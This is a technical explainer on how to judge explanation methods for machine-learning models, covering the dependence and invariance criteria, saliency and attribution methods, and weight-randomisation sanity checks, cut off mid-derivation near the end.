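# Criteria for a good explanation of a machine-learning model: dependence on weights and data, and invariance when behaviour is unchanged

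## What explanation methods produce

An explanation of a machine-learning model is an account of why the model gives the outputs it does. Large models contain millions of numbers or more, too many for anyone to read, so people use explanation methods. These procedures take a model, and usually one input, and return something a person can inspect. For a model that names the object in a photograph, the result is often a saliency map, a picture that gives each pixel a score and in which bright pixels are meant to be the ones that mattered to the output. A saliency map can look convincing even when it has nothing to do with the model. Two criteria guard against this: an explanation should change when what the model has learned changes (dependence), and it should stay the same when the model's behaviour stays the same (invariance).

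In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that a saliency map's convincing look proves little. They compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks where a picture changes sharply. This output depends only on the picture, not on any model or training data. The comparison used three photographs and the saliency maps that well-known methods gave for Inception v3, a neural network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Some of the maps looked strikingly like the edge detector's output, and those from guided backpropagation and its variants (defined below) came closest. The researchers also set everything in a photograph except its edges to zero and recomputed the maps. For guided backpropagation, the new maps looked much like the old ones.

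An edge drawing does not explain Inception v3, but it marks the object's outline, where a viewer expects the evidence to be. A viewer who judges by that expectation will accept the drawing as an explanation. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) judged methods this way when they compared their own with others in *SmoothGrad*. They had no correct answers to score against, so they inspected 200 images and asked, among other things, whether the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. An edge detector would do well by that standard on a photograph with a plain background.

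People can also reject an accurate map because it looks wrong. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which the paper's method also highlights the leaf. The surroundings of an object may well contribute to a classifier's answer. An experiment is needed to tell whether a map depends on the model, because looking at the map cannot settle it. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced a model's weights with random ones, some widely used methods still produced nearly the same maps.

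### Models, weights and gradients

A model, for present purposes, is a function with adjustable numbers inside it. A neural network computes its function in layers. Each layer multiplies the values that reach it by numbers called weights, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias, which counts as a weight in what follows), and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones alone. For three layers, in the notation of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, the whole network is

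f(x) = W³ φ(W² φ(W¹x + b¹) + b²) + b³,

where the W's hold the weights, the b's the biases, and φ is the nonlinear function.

Training typically starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct answers, or labels, on a set of examples. The final weights contain whatever the model has learned from those examples.

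An image classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Here, f(x) is the score of the class being studied, for an input x with features x₁ to xₙ (for an image, its pixels). The gradient of f at x has one entry for each feature, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the score changes when that feature alone changes slightly. For example, if raising a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, that pixel's entry is 3. Backpropagation computes all the entries in one pass through the network, from the score back to the pixels.

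The methods that follow return attributions, which give each feature a score for its part in one output. Wang and colleagues point out that the output alone does not determine these scores. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels needs 50,176 attribution scores, one per pixel, but has only a single class score to constrain them. Every method therefore makes a further assumption about what it means for a feature to matter.

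### Methods that use the gradient

The simplest method returns the gradient, ∂f/∂x, to find the pixels to which the score is most sensitive. Its best-known weakness is saturation, which Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate with a network of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays constant. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, although x is the only input that could have produced the output.

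Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the feature's value, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, to turn a sensitivity into a contribution. Smilkov and colleagues warn of two side effects. A sharp edge in the photograph can create an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. A pixel with value 0 always scores 0, so if 0 encodes black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises it correctly.

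Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, measures contributions against a reference input x′, for images commonly an all-black picture:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The method averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference input x′ to the actual input x, then multiplies each feature's average by that feature's change from x′ to x. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough. Averaging along the path is meant to credit features whose effect has levelled off by the time the path reaches x. In the saturated example with reference 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in output. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

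SmoothGrad aims to remove visual noise. Smilkov and colleagues found that the gradient can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person, so they average it over n copies of the input with random noise added:

SG(x) = (1/n) Σ ∂f/∂x evaluated at x + gⱼ, where each gⱼ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that the averaged map changed little beyond 50 noisy copies of the image, and that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values worked best. It also reports that a map's appearance depends a good deal on how the scores are displayed. Absolute values gave clearer pictures than signed ones on ImageNet. Without a cap on the few largest scores, a map may be almost black.

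Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, serves to locate the region of an image that supports one class in particular. It applies to convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the image; each filter k yields a grid of values Aᵏ, a feature map, that records where in the image the filter responded. Grad-CAM takes the last such layer, averages the gradient of the class score over the Z positions of each grid, and uses the averages to weight the grids:

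αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, and the map is ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

The ReLU keeps only the locations that count in favour of the class. For the older networks VGG and AlexNet, the resulting map is a coarse 14-by-14 grid, which is then enlarged to cover the image.

### Methods that change the backward pass

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation to show which parts of an image activate units in a network's higher layers. It differs from ordinary backpropagation only at the ReLUs. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at a ReLU whose input, a, was negative when the network processed the image. Guided backpropagation also blocks it where the signal arriving from above, R, is negative, so it passes on R when R > 0 and a > 0, and 0 otherwise. The resulting picture is sharp, but Springenberg and colleagues note that it is not a true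 gradient. It also barely depends on the class being explained. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues got almost the same picture for either animal. Multiplying the guided backpropagation picture by the Grad-CAM map gives guided Grad-CAM, which is meant to be both fine-grained and specific to one class.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, sends back the score in place of the gradient. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, designed it to split a classifier's output into amounts that individual pixels contribute for or against the decision. The output unit starts with relevance f(x). Each unit k then hands its relevance Rₖ down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each supplied:

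share of unit i = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ,

where aᵢ is the value of unit i and wᵢₖ the weight between the two. A unit with relevance 3 whose inputs supplied 8 and −2 hands down 4 and −1. The total stays the same from layer to layer. Bach and colleagues state LRP as a set of such constraints, which several rules can satisfy; a common one, the ε-rule, adds a small constant to the denominator to keep the division stable.

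DeepLIFT (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*) combines a backward pass with a reference input. For each unit, it computes the difference Δ between the unit's value on the actual input and its value on the reference, and it requires the inputs' contributions to add up to the difference in the output. The purpose is again to give inputs credit where the gradient is zero. For a weighted sum, input i contributes wᵢΔxᵢ. For a ReLU, the Rescale rule replaces the slope at one point with the ratio Δoutput/Δinput, and these ratios multiply along the network as derivatives do. In the saturated example, the input to the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is ½. x therefore receives 2 × ½ = 1, as with integrated gradients.

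Methods that are described differently can produce the same explanation. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof by Ancona and colleagues that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and LRP's ε-rule both reduce to gradient times input in a ReLU network without biases when the reference input is all zeros.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Applied to a model, the players are the features, and the purpose is to divide the output so that each feature receives its average effect over every order in which one could reveal the features. Write v(T) for the model's expected output when only the features in the set T are known. Then

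φᵢ = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] · [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)],

with the sum running over all sets T that leave out feature i. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave this version the name SHAP. They proved that, once one has fixed what a missing feature means, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: they sum to the output, they give nothing to a missing feature, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so for images software has to approximate.

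Even well-regarded methods can disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with reference (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, the smaller value, which limits the output. Shapley values give each feature ½, because raising either one alone from the reference leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two somewhat subjective. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many such disagreements to unstated choices, such as the reference input. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

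### A linear model by hand

Most of these definitions are easy to check on a linear model. Let f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights w = (2, −3) and input x = (4, 1), so that f(x) = 8 − 3 = 5. The gradient equals the weights, (2, −3), for every input. SmoothGrad averages identical gradients, so it also returns w. For integrated gradients, the average gradient along the path is again w, so each feature receives (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · wᵢ. Lundberg and Lee derive the same expression for Shapley values when the features are independent, with the average input replacing the reference x′.

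| Method | Reference (0, 0) | Reference (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | (2, −3) | (2, −3) |
| Gradient times input, LRP | (8, −3) | (8, −3) |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Shapley values | (8, −3) | (6, 0) |

The methods in the upper two rows use no reference, so their values are the same in both columns. In the bottom row, the second feature's attribution changes from −3 to 0 because the input and the new reference have the same value for that feature, although the model still uses it. Both attributions are complete, meaning that they sum to the change in output from the reference: 8 − 3 = 5 from (0, 0), and 6 + 0 = 6 from (1, 1), where f = −1. Changing the weights to (−1, 2) changes every nonzero entry in the table. The table omits guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM because the model has no ReLU or convolutional layer for them to work on.

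Adebayo and colleagues' result for integrated gradients has an extra factor of ½, which comes from a mistaken α inside the integral. With that factor, the attributions for reference (0, 0) would be (4, −1.5), which add up to 2.5 instead of the required 5.

### Behaviour, mechanism and data

Wang and colleagues describe a classifier, examined by Ribeiro and colleagues, that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Someone who asks for an explanation of it may want any of several things.

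One thing to explain about a network is its input-output behaviour, such as how its score for "wolf" responds to what is in the picture. For example, adding snow might raise the score, while changing the animal's ears might not. Sundararajan and colleagues state that attribution methods are meant to help people understand this behaviour. This kind of understanding doesn't include how the network arrives at its score.

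The internal mechanism is the calculation itself, meaning which units respond to snow and through which weights they affect the score. Two networks with different weights can always give the same outputs but calculate them differently. For example, one may compute 2x₁ − 3x₂ in a single step, while the other computes 4x₁ − 6x₂ and then halves it. Sarpong and Commey treat the study of mechanism, called mechanistic interpretability, as a separate field from attribution. It has its own tools, including probes (small classifiers trained on a network's internal values) and sparse autoencoders (which break those values down into simpler components).

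Finally, a person may care less about the model than about the relation between inputs and labels in the training data. For example, someone who maintains a collection of photographs would want to know if most of those labelled "wolf" show snow. A medical researcher might likewise study a model of X-ray images to learn which signs accompany a disease. A model can miss a regularity in its data or pick up only one of several, so an accurate account of the model may still be a poor account of the data. Adebayo and colleagues accordingly say that an explanation used to debug a model must depend on the model's weights, while one used to learn how images relate to labels must depend on the training labels.

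## The two criteria stated precisely

### From training data to explanation

Let D be the training data, θ the weights, f_θ the function that the weights compute, and E(θ, x) the explanation that a method returns for an input x. The chain from data to explanation is then:

D → θ → f_θ, and (θ, x) → E(θ, x).

Different weights θ can produce the same function f, so it matters whether an explanation method depends on θ or only on f. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, write a method as Φ(f, x), with the function as an argument. This notation suits methods that only feed inputs to the model and observe the outputs. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation apply their own rules at each layer, so they could treat two networks with the same f differently, which the notation E(θ, x) allows.

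The two criteria are then:

- Dependence: for some weights θ and θ′ with different functions, and some input x, E(θ, x) ≠ E(θ′, x).
- Invariance: for all weights θ and θ′ with f_θ(z) = f_θ′(z) at every input z, E(θ, x) = E(θ′, x) at every input x.

Sundararajan and colleagues made invariance an axiom for attributions, under the name implementation invariance.

A single pair of models can refute invariance, if the two always give the same outputs but receive different explanations, whereas a single pair is enough to establish dependence. Dependence in this form is a very weak requirement, so experimenters usually ask for more, such as a large change in E after a drastic change to the model.

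Invariance means that, for a given x, E has the same value for all weights that compute the same function f. We can therefore write E(θ, x) = G(f_θ, x). Dependence means that G is not the same for every f. Together, the criteria require an explanation to depend on the weights, but only through the function they compute.

### Four explainers and a one-unit network

A network with one input, one hidden unit and two weights is enough to tell the criteria apart:

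f(x) = v·ReLU(u·x).

For any positive number c, ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying u by c and dividing v by c doesn't change any output. With (u, v) = (2, 3) the network computes 3·ReLU(2x), and with (6, 1) it computes ReLU(6x). Both equal 6·ReLU(x) for every x. But the weights (2, 4) give 8·ReLU(x), a different function.

The table shows what four explainers return for these networks at x = 1. The noise values are examples of random draws.

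| Explainer | (2, 3) | (6, 1) | (2, 4) | Dependent? | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant picture | same picture | same picture | same picture | no | yes |
| Raw weights | (2, 3) | (6, 1) | (2, 4) | yes | no |
| Random noise | 0.4 | −1.3 | 0.9 | only by accident | no |
| Gradient | 6 | 6 | 8 | yes | yes |

The constant picture is invariant for a trivial reason: it never changes at all. An edge detector belongs in the same row.

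The raw weights have the opposite fault. They fully determine f, but they differ between (2, 3) and (6, 1), even though the model behaves the same way at both.

An explainer that outputs random noise would pass a test that checks only whether the explanation changes when the weights do. Running the explainer twice on the same network shows that its output also changes when the model does not.

The gradient at x = 1 is the product u·v. Backpropagation uses both weights to compute it, but the result is the same for every pair of positive weights with the same product. At x = −1 the gradient is 0 for all three networks, including (2, 4). The gradient can still satisfy the dependence criterion, which requires a change at only one input.

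### Why the criteria are necessary but not sufficient

A method that lacks dependence gives the same explanation for the classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow as for one that uses the animal's ears, so nobody can tell from the explanation which classifier they have. A method that lacks invariance can give different explanations for two classifiers that agree on every possible photograph, and the difference cannot be about behaviour. Someone studying a network's internal mechanism may want to see that difference, so the case for invariance holds only when the aim is to explain behaviour.

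Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects a model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, find that much work on it rests on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If so, a method is unfaithful if it interprets two models differently when they make the same decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg add that, in theory, interpretations could count as faithful if all models that make exactly the same decisions received the same interpretation. This goes too far, because a method that returns the same picture for every model would qualify.

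The two criteria together are not sufficient for a good explanation. An explainer that returns the gradient with its sign reversed meets both, giving −6, −6 and −8 for the three networks in the table, but it gets the direction of every effect wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional explainer that comes close to this and would also appeal to its users. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with its help, because the explanations look more sensible when the model is right, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. If one fixes the random choices in advance for each text, this explainer meets both criteria, because its output then depends on the model only through the model's answer.

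The criteria can therefore rule a method out, but meeting them doesn't prove that a method is good. More generally, Adebayo and colleagues argue that every explanation method has some invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that don't affect its output. If an invariance conflicts with what a task requires, the method can safely be rejected for that task. For example, an edge detector is invariant to every change of model, so it is useless for debugging a model but still suitable for finding outlines.

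Under the same principle, the gradient can be a poor explanation. Adding 5 to every output of a model leaves all its gradients unchanged, but if a bank approves each applicant whose score is above 0, those 5 points may turn most refusals into approvals. The gradient can still be used to find which features raise the score, but not to explain to an applicant why the bank said yes. Adebayo and colleagues' principle covers only invariances that a method should not have, and the invariance criterion adds those that it should have but lacks.

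### Choices that a formal version must make

Anyone who turns the definitions into a test has to settle several things that they leave open. Research on faithfulness shows how much can hang on such decisions. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compared three common measures:

- infidelity, the error made when one uses the attributions to predict how the score responds to changes in the input;
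- sufficiency, the drop in the score when only the highlighted part of the input remains;
- comprehensiveness, the drop in the score when one deletes the highlighted part.

They proved that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They see the measures as versions of one incomplete requirement that differ in which comparisons they include, how they assess each one and how they combine the results. Their framework covers only tests of a fixed model. Tests that compare models raise the same issues and also require a definition of when two models behave alike.

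#### Which changes count

To test dependence, an experimenter might replace all the weights with random numbers, retrain the model on shuffled labels, or adjust a single layer. A method's explanations could change when all the learned weights are replaced, yet stay the same when a model switches from relying on snow to relying on ears. To test invariance, the experimenter might rescale a unit as above, reorder the units in a layer, or build the same function with a different architecture.

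Some definitions state the choices they depend on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution's faithfulness relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. The attribution's scores must predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance, and the interventions must produce only states that training has prepared the model for.

#### How to compare explanations

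*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 sources on evaluating explanations and reports many measures of similarity in use, including distances between the scores, correlations between the rankings of features, overlap between the top few features, and structural similarity between images.

The choice of similarity measure can determine whether an attribution counts as changed. A linear model with weights (2, −3) and input (4, 1) has the gradient-times-input attribution (8, −3). Doubling the weights gives (16, −6). The feature ranking and the vector's direction stay the same, but the distance between the two attributions is about 8.5. Reversing the signs of the original weights gives (−8, 3). Comparing absolute values, as is common for saliency maps, would show no change, even though each feature now pushes the output the other way. Adebayo and colleagues used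 four measures, including rank correlation with and without absolute values.

A test also needs a rule for combining results over many inputs. Dembinsky and colleagues call the mean the most natural choice, but note that some researchers use the worst case instead. A method that is stable on average may still fail badly on a few inputs.

#### What counts as the same behaviour

Behaviour can mean the model's scores or the decisions that people base on them. The functions 6·ReLU(x) and 8·ReLU(x) are both positive exactly when x is positive, so with a threshold at 0 they always lead to the same decision. Jacovi and Goldberg state their condition in terms of decisions. By that standard the gradient is not invariant, because for positive x it is 6 for one function and 8 for the other.

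The definition above requires two models to agree on all possible inputs, including pictures of pure static. No experimenter can try every picture, so exact agreement usually has to come from a construction such as the rescaled unit. A stricter condition requires equal explanations whenever two models agree on all realistic inputs. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) call this strong implementation invariance in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. One can also accept approximate agreement, which leads to a graded version of both criteria.

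### Small changes and large changes

Two networks from separate training runs almost never compute exactly the same function, so the exact form of invariance rarely applies to them. The graded form requires that a small change in f produce only a small change in E. Jacovi and Goldberg make a more general case for grading. They argue that an explanation loses information by simplifying the model's reasoning, so a critic can always find a counterexample to strict faithfulness. They prefer to measure how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

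Lin and colleagues proved a graded form of invariance for removal-based methods, which withhold features from the model and summarise the effect on its output. Shapley values are one such method. For a model with d features, the Shapley attributions φ and φ′ of two models f and f′ satisfy

‖φ − φ′‖ ≤ 2√d · max |f − f′|.

The left side is the Euclidean distance between the attributions, and the maximum on the right is the largest gap between the models' outputs. This maximum is over all inputs if the method fills in withheld features from a reference input, or from the data regardless of the remaining features. If the method instead uses values that fit the remaining features, the maximum is over realistic inputs only.

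Suppose two models with 100 features never differ by more than 0.01 in the probability they output. Their Shapley attributions can then lie at most 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 apart. If the models' outputs are identical, their attributions must be too, so exact invariance is a special case of the bound. The bound weakens as the number of features grows. For a 224 by 224 image with each pixel as a feature, the factor is 448, and the same gap of 0.01 allows a distance of 4.48, which is large for a model whose output lies between 0 and 1. Lin and colleagues describe their bounds as conservative.

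A method can satisfy exact invariance and still fail the graded version. Adding the ripple 0.001·sin(10,000x) to the function 6·ReLU(x) changes no output by more than 0.001, but for positive x the gradient, which was 6, now swings between −4 and 16. The gradient depends only on the function, as exact invariance requires, but two functions with nearly equal values can have very different slopes.

Graded invariance needs a counterpart for the same reason that exact invariance does. Lin and colleagues point out that a method that assigns 0 to every feature is perfectly robust but meaningless. The counterpart is that a large change in f should produce a large change in E.

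Fel and colleagues base a test on a version of this, which requires that two models trained on the same task receive different explanations for an input when their predictions for it differ. They train several networks, each with a different portion of the data left out, and compare the explanations of the same image. If both networks classify the image correctly, the explanations should be close. If only one does, they should be further apart. Two saliency maps are practically never identical, so the test needs a distance measure and a threshold. They look for the threshold that best separates the two groups of distances, and score a method by how well that threshold separates them.

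Their requirement that explanations be similar goes beyond invariance. Two networks that both answer "wolf" for one photograph may rely on different features and disagree about another photograph. An accurate method would then give different explanations and score worse on this test.

For some methods, the converse follows from completeness. If attributions are complete and f(x) − f(x′) differs by δ between two models, the sums of their attributions also differ by δ, so the two attributions are at least δ/√d apart. With 100 features and δ = 0.5, this minimum distance is 0.05. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a fixed reference both have this guarantee. For the bank's 5 extra points, however, the minimum is 0, because the points raise f(x) and f(x′) equally and δ is 0.

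### Other lists of requirements

Many published lists of requirements for a good explanation include neither criterion explicitly. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) lists three requirements. Sensitivity should be low, so that nearby inputs with the same output have similar explanations. Faithfulness should be high, so that the attributions of a group of features correlate with the change in output from setting those features to reference values. Complexity should be low, with the attribution concentrated on few features.

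The sensitivity, complexity and faithfulness measures each apply to one model at a time. An explanation that shows the same picture with a single bright pixel for every input would get a perfect score for sensitivity and complexity, and only the faithfulness measure could detect the problem. Bhatt and colleagues justify low sensitivity with a principle from the philosophy of science that explanations should vary in proportion to changes in the system they explain. That principle would come close to the graded forms of both criteria if it were applied to changes in the model instead of the input.

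In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Chen, Subhash and colleagues (2022) sort published measures under sensitivity, faithfulness, complexity and homogeneity. They also warn that authors use one term for different quantities and different terms for the same one, so a shared heading such as "faithfulness" may cover different quantities in two lists.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review, covers invariance under "consistency", one of its twelve properties. Consistency requires identical inputs to have identical explanations, so random noise would fail. For methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, it also requires two models with the same outputs for all inputs to have the same explanations.

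Dembinsky and colleagues include both criteria in different parts of their scheme. They classify tests that randomise weights or labels under fidelity, their term for faithfulness. They classify attacks that alter a model's weights to change its explanations, while nearly preserving its predictions, under continuity, the requirement that similar cases have similar explanations. They observe that explanations should depend on a model's parameters, but that this dependence also lets an attacker manipulate them. If an explanation depends on the weights only through f, an attacker can manipulate it only by changing f at least slightly, or on inputs that nobody checks.

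Few of the sources that Dembinsky and colleagues review propose tests of either kind. Five propose randomising weights, two propose randomising labels and four propose using the attacks. By comparison, 119 propose checking explanations against data sets with known or human-supplied answers.

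## Randomising the weights: the test, its results and why some methods fail it

The most direct way to test whether explanations depend on what a model has learned is to destroy that learning and see whether the explanations change. In their weight-randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues replace a trained network's weights with random numbers but keep its architecture, including the layers, filter sizes and ReLUs. They apply the same explanation method to the same image before and after the change, then compare the two saliency maps. If the maps are nearly identical, the method fails the test.

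### The procedure

The main version of the test, cascading randomisation, works down from the output:

1. Compute the saliency map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random ones and compute the map again.
3. Leave that layer random, do the same to the layer below it, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

Randomising the output layer ruins the network's predictions, so a map that explains those predictions should change at the first replacement. In the other version, independent randomisation, the experimenter randomises a single layer and leaves the others trained, which shows how much a map depends on that layer. Adebayo and colleagues drew their random weights from a truncated normal distribution and got the same results with a uniform one.

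They compared the maps with four measures:

- Rank correlation with signs: rank the pixels of each map by score and correlate the two rankings. The result is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated maps.
- Rank correlation with absolute values: do the same after dropping the minus signs.
- Structural similarity (SSIM): compare small windows of the two maps for brightness, contrast and pattern.
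- Histograms of gradients (HOG): divide each map into cells, record the directions in which brightness changes within each cell, and correlate the records. This measures whether the outlines in the two maps run the same way.

The rank correlation of the absolute scores can differ widely from that of the signed scores. Suppose that four pixels score (9, −6, 3, −1) before randomisation and (−8, −5, 2, 1) after it. The absolute values keep the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. But two of the four signs have flipped, and the rank correlation of the signed scores is −0.2.

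To learn what counts as a low value, the researchers compared real saliency maps for 50 ImageNet images with random noise. The four measures each averaged at most 0.005. Comparing two images of uniform noise gave 0.078 on the HOG measure, so only values well above that indicate that two maps share a structure.

### What the experiments of 2018 found

For ImageNet photographs, Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3. They randomised it in 17 blocks, each time replacing the filter weights, the biases and the variables that rescale values between layers. They also tested two small networks, one convolutional and one with only fully connected layers (in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below). They trained both networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, which has small pictures of clothing. Before randomisation, the networks had learned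 MNIST well, classifying 99.2 and 98.7 per cent of the test images correctly.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass the test, because their maps changed as the randomisation proceeded. They concluded that guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM fail, because their maps showed no change however much of the network was random. Randomising single layers led to the same division. For an Inception v4 network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, the guided backpropagation map from the trained network was almost indistinguishable from the map after all the weights had been randomised.

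Integrated gradients and gradient times input fell in between. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still recognisable after several blocks of the network had been randomised. SSIM, HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values all reflected this resemblance. But the rank correlation of signed values dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, and on Inception v3 it followed the same curve as for the plain gradient. The absolute values still showed much the same bird, although the evidence for and against the class had been scrambled.

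Whether Grad-CAM passes the test also depends on how similarity is measured. By SSIM on Inception v3, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation, which failed.

One of the 2018 results was partly due to a bug in the original code, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* (2019). The bug kept the maps of guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM identical when the randomisation reached the early layers. It may also have affected the X-ray example, since all of that network's layers were random. In the 2019 paper's own experiments, randomising the last layer still left the guided backpropagation map unchanged. Guided backpropagation is therefore insensitive to a network's later layers, those nearest the output, but not to all of its weights.

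### Multiplying by the input keeps its outline

The mixed result for gradient times input follows from its formula. The method gives pixel i the score xᵢgᵢ, where xᵢ is the pixel's value and gᵢ is the gradient at that pixel. Suppose that randomising the weights turns the gradient into unrelated random numbers, positive as often as negative. The signs of the scores are then random, but their sizes still depend on the pixel values. A pixel with value 0 still scores 0, and a pixel with a larger value tends to have a larger absolute score, so the map of absolute values is a grainy copy of the image.

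Adebayo and colleagues checked this by multiplying an image by random vectors in place of gradients. The structure of the image dominated the result, especially when most pixels were zero, as in MNIST digits on their black background.

The size of the effect is easy to work out for a simple image in which a share p of the pixels have value 1 and the rest have value 0. Multiply it by two unrelated random gradients. For a large image, the rank correlation between the two maps, with absolute values, is about

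3(1 − p) / (3(1 − p) + p²).

If the digit covers a fifth of the picture (p = 0.8), the correlation is 2.4/2.44, or 0.98, even though the gradients are unrelated. It is this high because the zeros share the bottom ranks in both maps, and only the order of the remaining pixels is random. The correlation is 0.86 when p = ½ and 0 when there are no zeros. If the maps keep their signs, it is about 0 for every p.

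The same argument applies to integrated gradients with a black reference input, which also multiplies by the image, and to DeepLIFT and the ε-rule of layer-wise relevance propagation where these reduce to gradient times input. This doesn't make the scores wrong, because if black counts as the absence of a feature, a black pixel has contributed nothing, whatever the weights are. But the outline in such a map comes from the photograph, and only the signs and relative sizes of the scores within it can provide information about the model.

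### A single random filter already marks edges

Convolutional networks have a further source of outlines, even when the map involves no multiplication by the input. Adebayo and colleagues analyse the smallest possible case, a network that slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights over a grey picture, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

f(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU(sᵢⱼ), with sᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ wₖₗ xᵢ₋ₖ,ⱼ₋ₗ and k, l each running over −1, 0 and 1.

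Away from the border, the pixel xᵢⱼ enters nine of the sums s, and it enters the one at position (i + k, j + l) with weight wₖₗ. A ReLU passes on a small change only if its sum is positive. Let a be 1 at positions where the sum is positive and 0 elsewhere. Adding the nine contributions gives

∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ.

The gradient therefore depends on the picture only through the pattern of ones and zeros around each pixel. In an evenly lit area, all the sums have the same sign, so every pixel has the same gradient, which is either the sum of the nine weights or 0. The pattern can change only where the picture changes.

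A single row of pixels shows the effect. Let the row be 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 and let the filter compute 2xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ − 2xᵢ₋₁ at each position with two neighbours. The result is −1 among the ones and −3 among the threes, so the ReLU blocks both. Only the fourth and fifth positions, on either side of the step, give positive sums, 3 and 1. The output is therefore

(2x₅ − x₄ − 2x₃) + (2x₆ − x₅ − 2x₄) = −2x₃ − 3x₄ + x₅ + 2x₆,

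and the gradient is (0, 0, −2, −3, 1, 2, 0, 0). Nobody trained this filter to find edges, yet the saliency map is blank except around the step. Other weights would give other numbers, but any departure from the even background would again lie next to the step.

The calculation explains why a map from an untrained network can look like a drawing of the object. It doesn't explain why a map would stay the same when the weights change, since the values at the edge depend on the weights, and the gradient of Inception v3 did change. For deeper networks, Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that a similar principle may apply. They add that a map that doesn't depend on the weights may still contain some information about the architecture, because convolutional networks with random weights are useful for tasks such as removing noise from pictures.

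### Guided backpropagation redraws the input

Guided backpropagation needs a different explanation, because its maps keep more than an outline. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that the method approximately returns the input image when the network is untrained, because its extra ReLU removes negative signals during the backward pass.

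Their network has one convolutional layer with N filters, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that computes the class scores. All weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. Take one patch y of the image, the part that a filter covers at one position. A filter w responds to the patch only if w·y > 0. Let vᵢ be the weight that connects the response of filter wᵢ at this position to the class score. Guided backpropagation then sends back to the patch a signal proportional to

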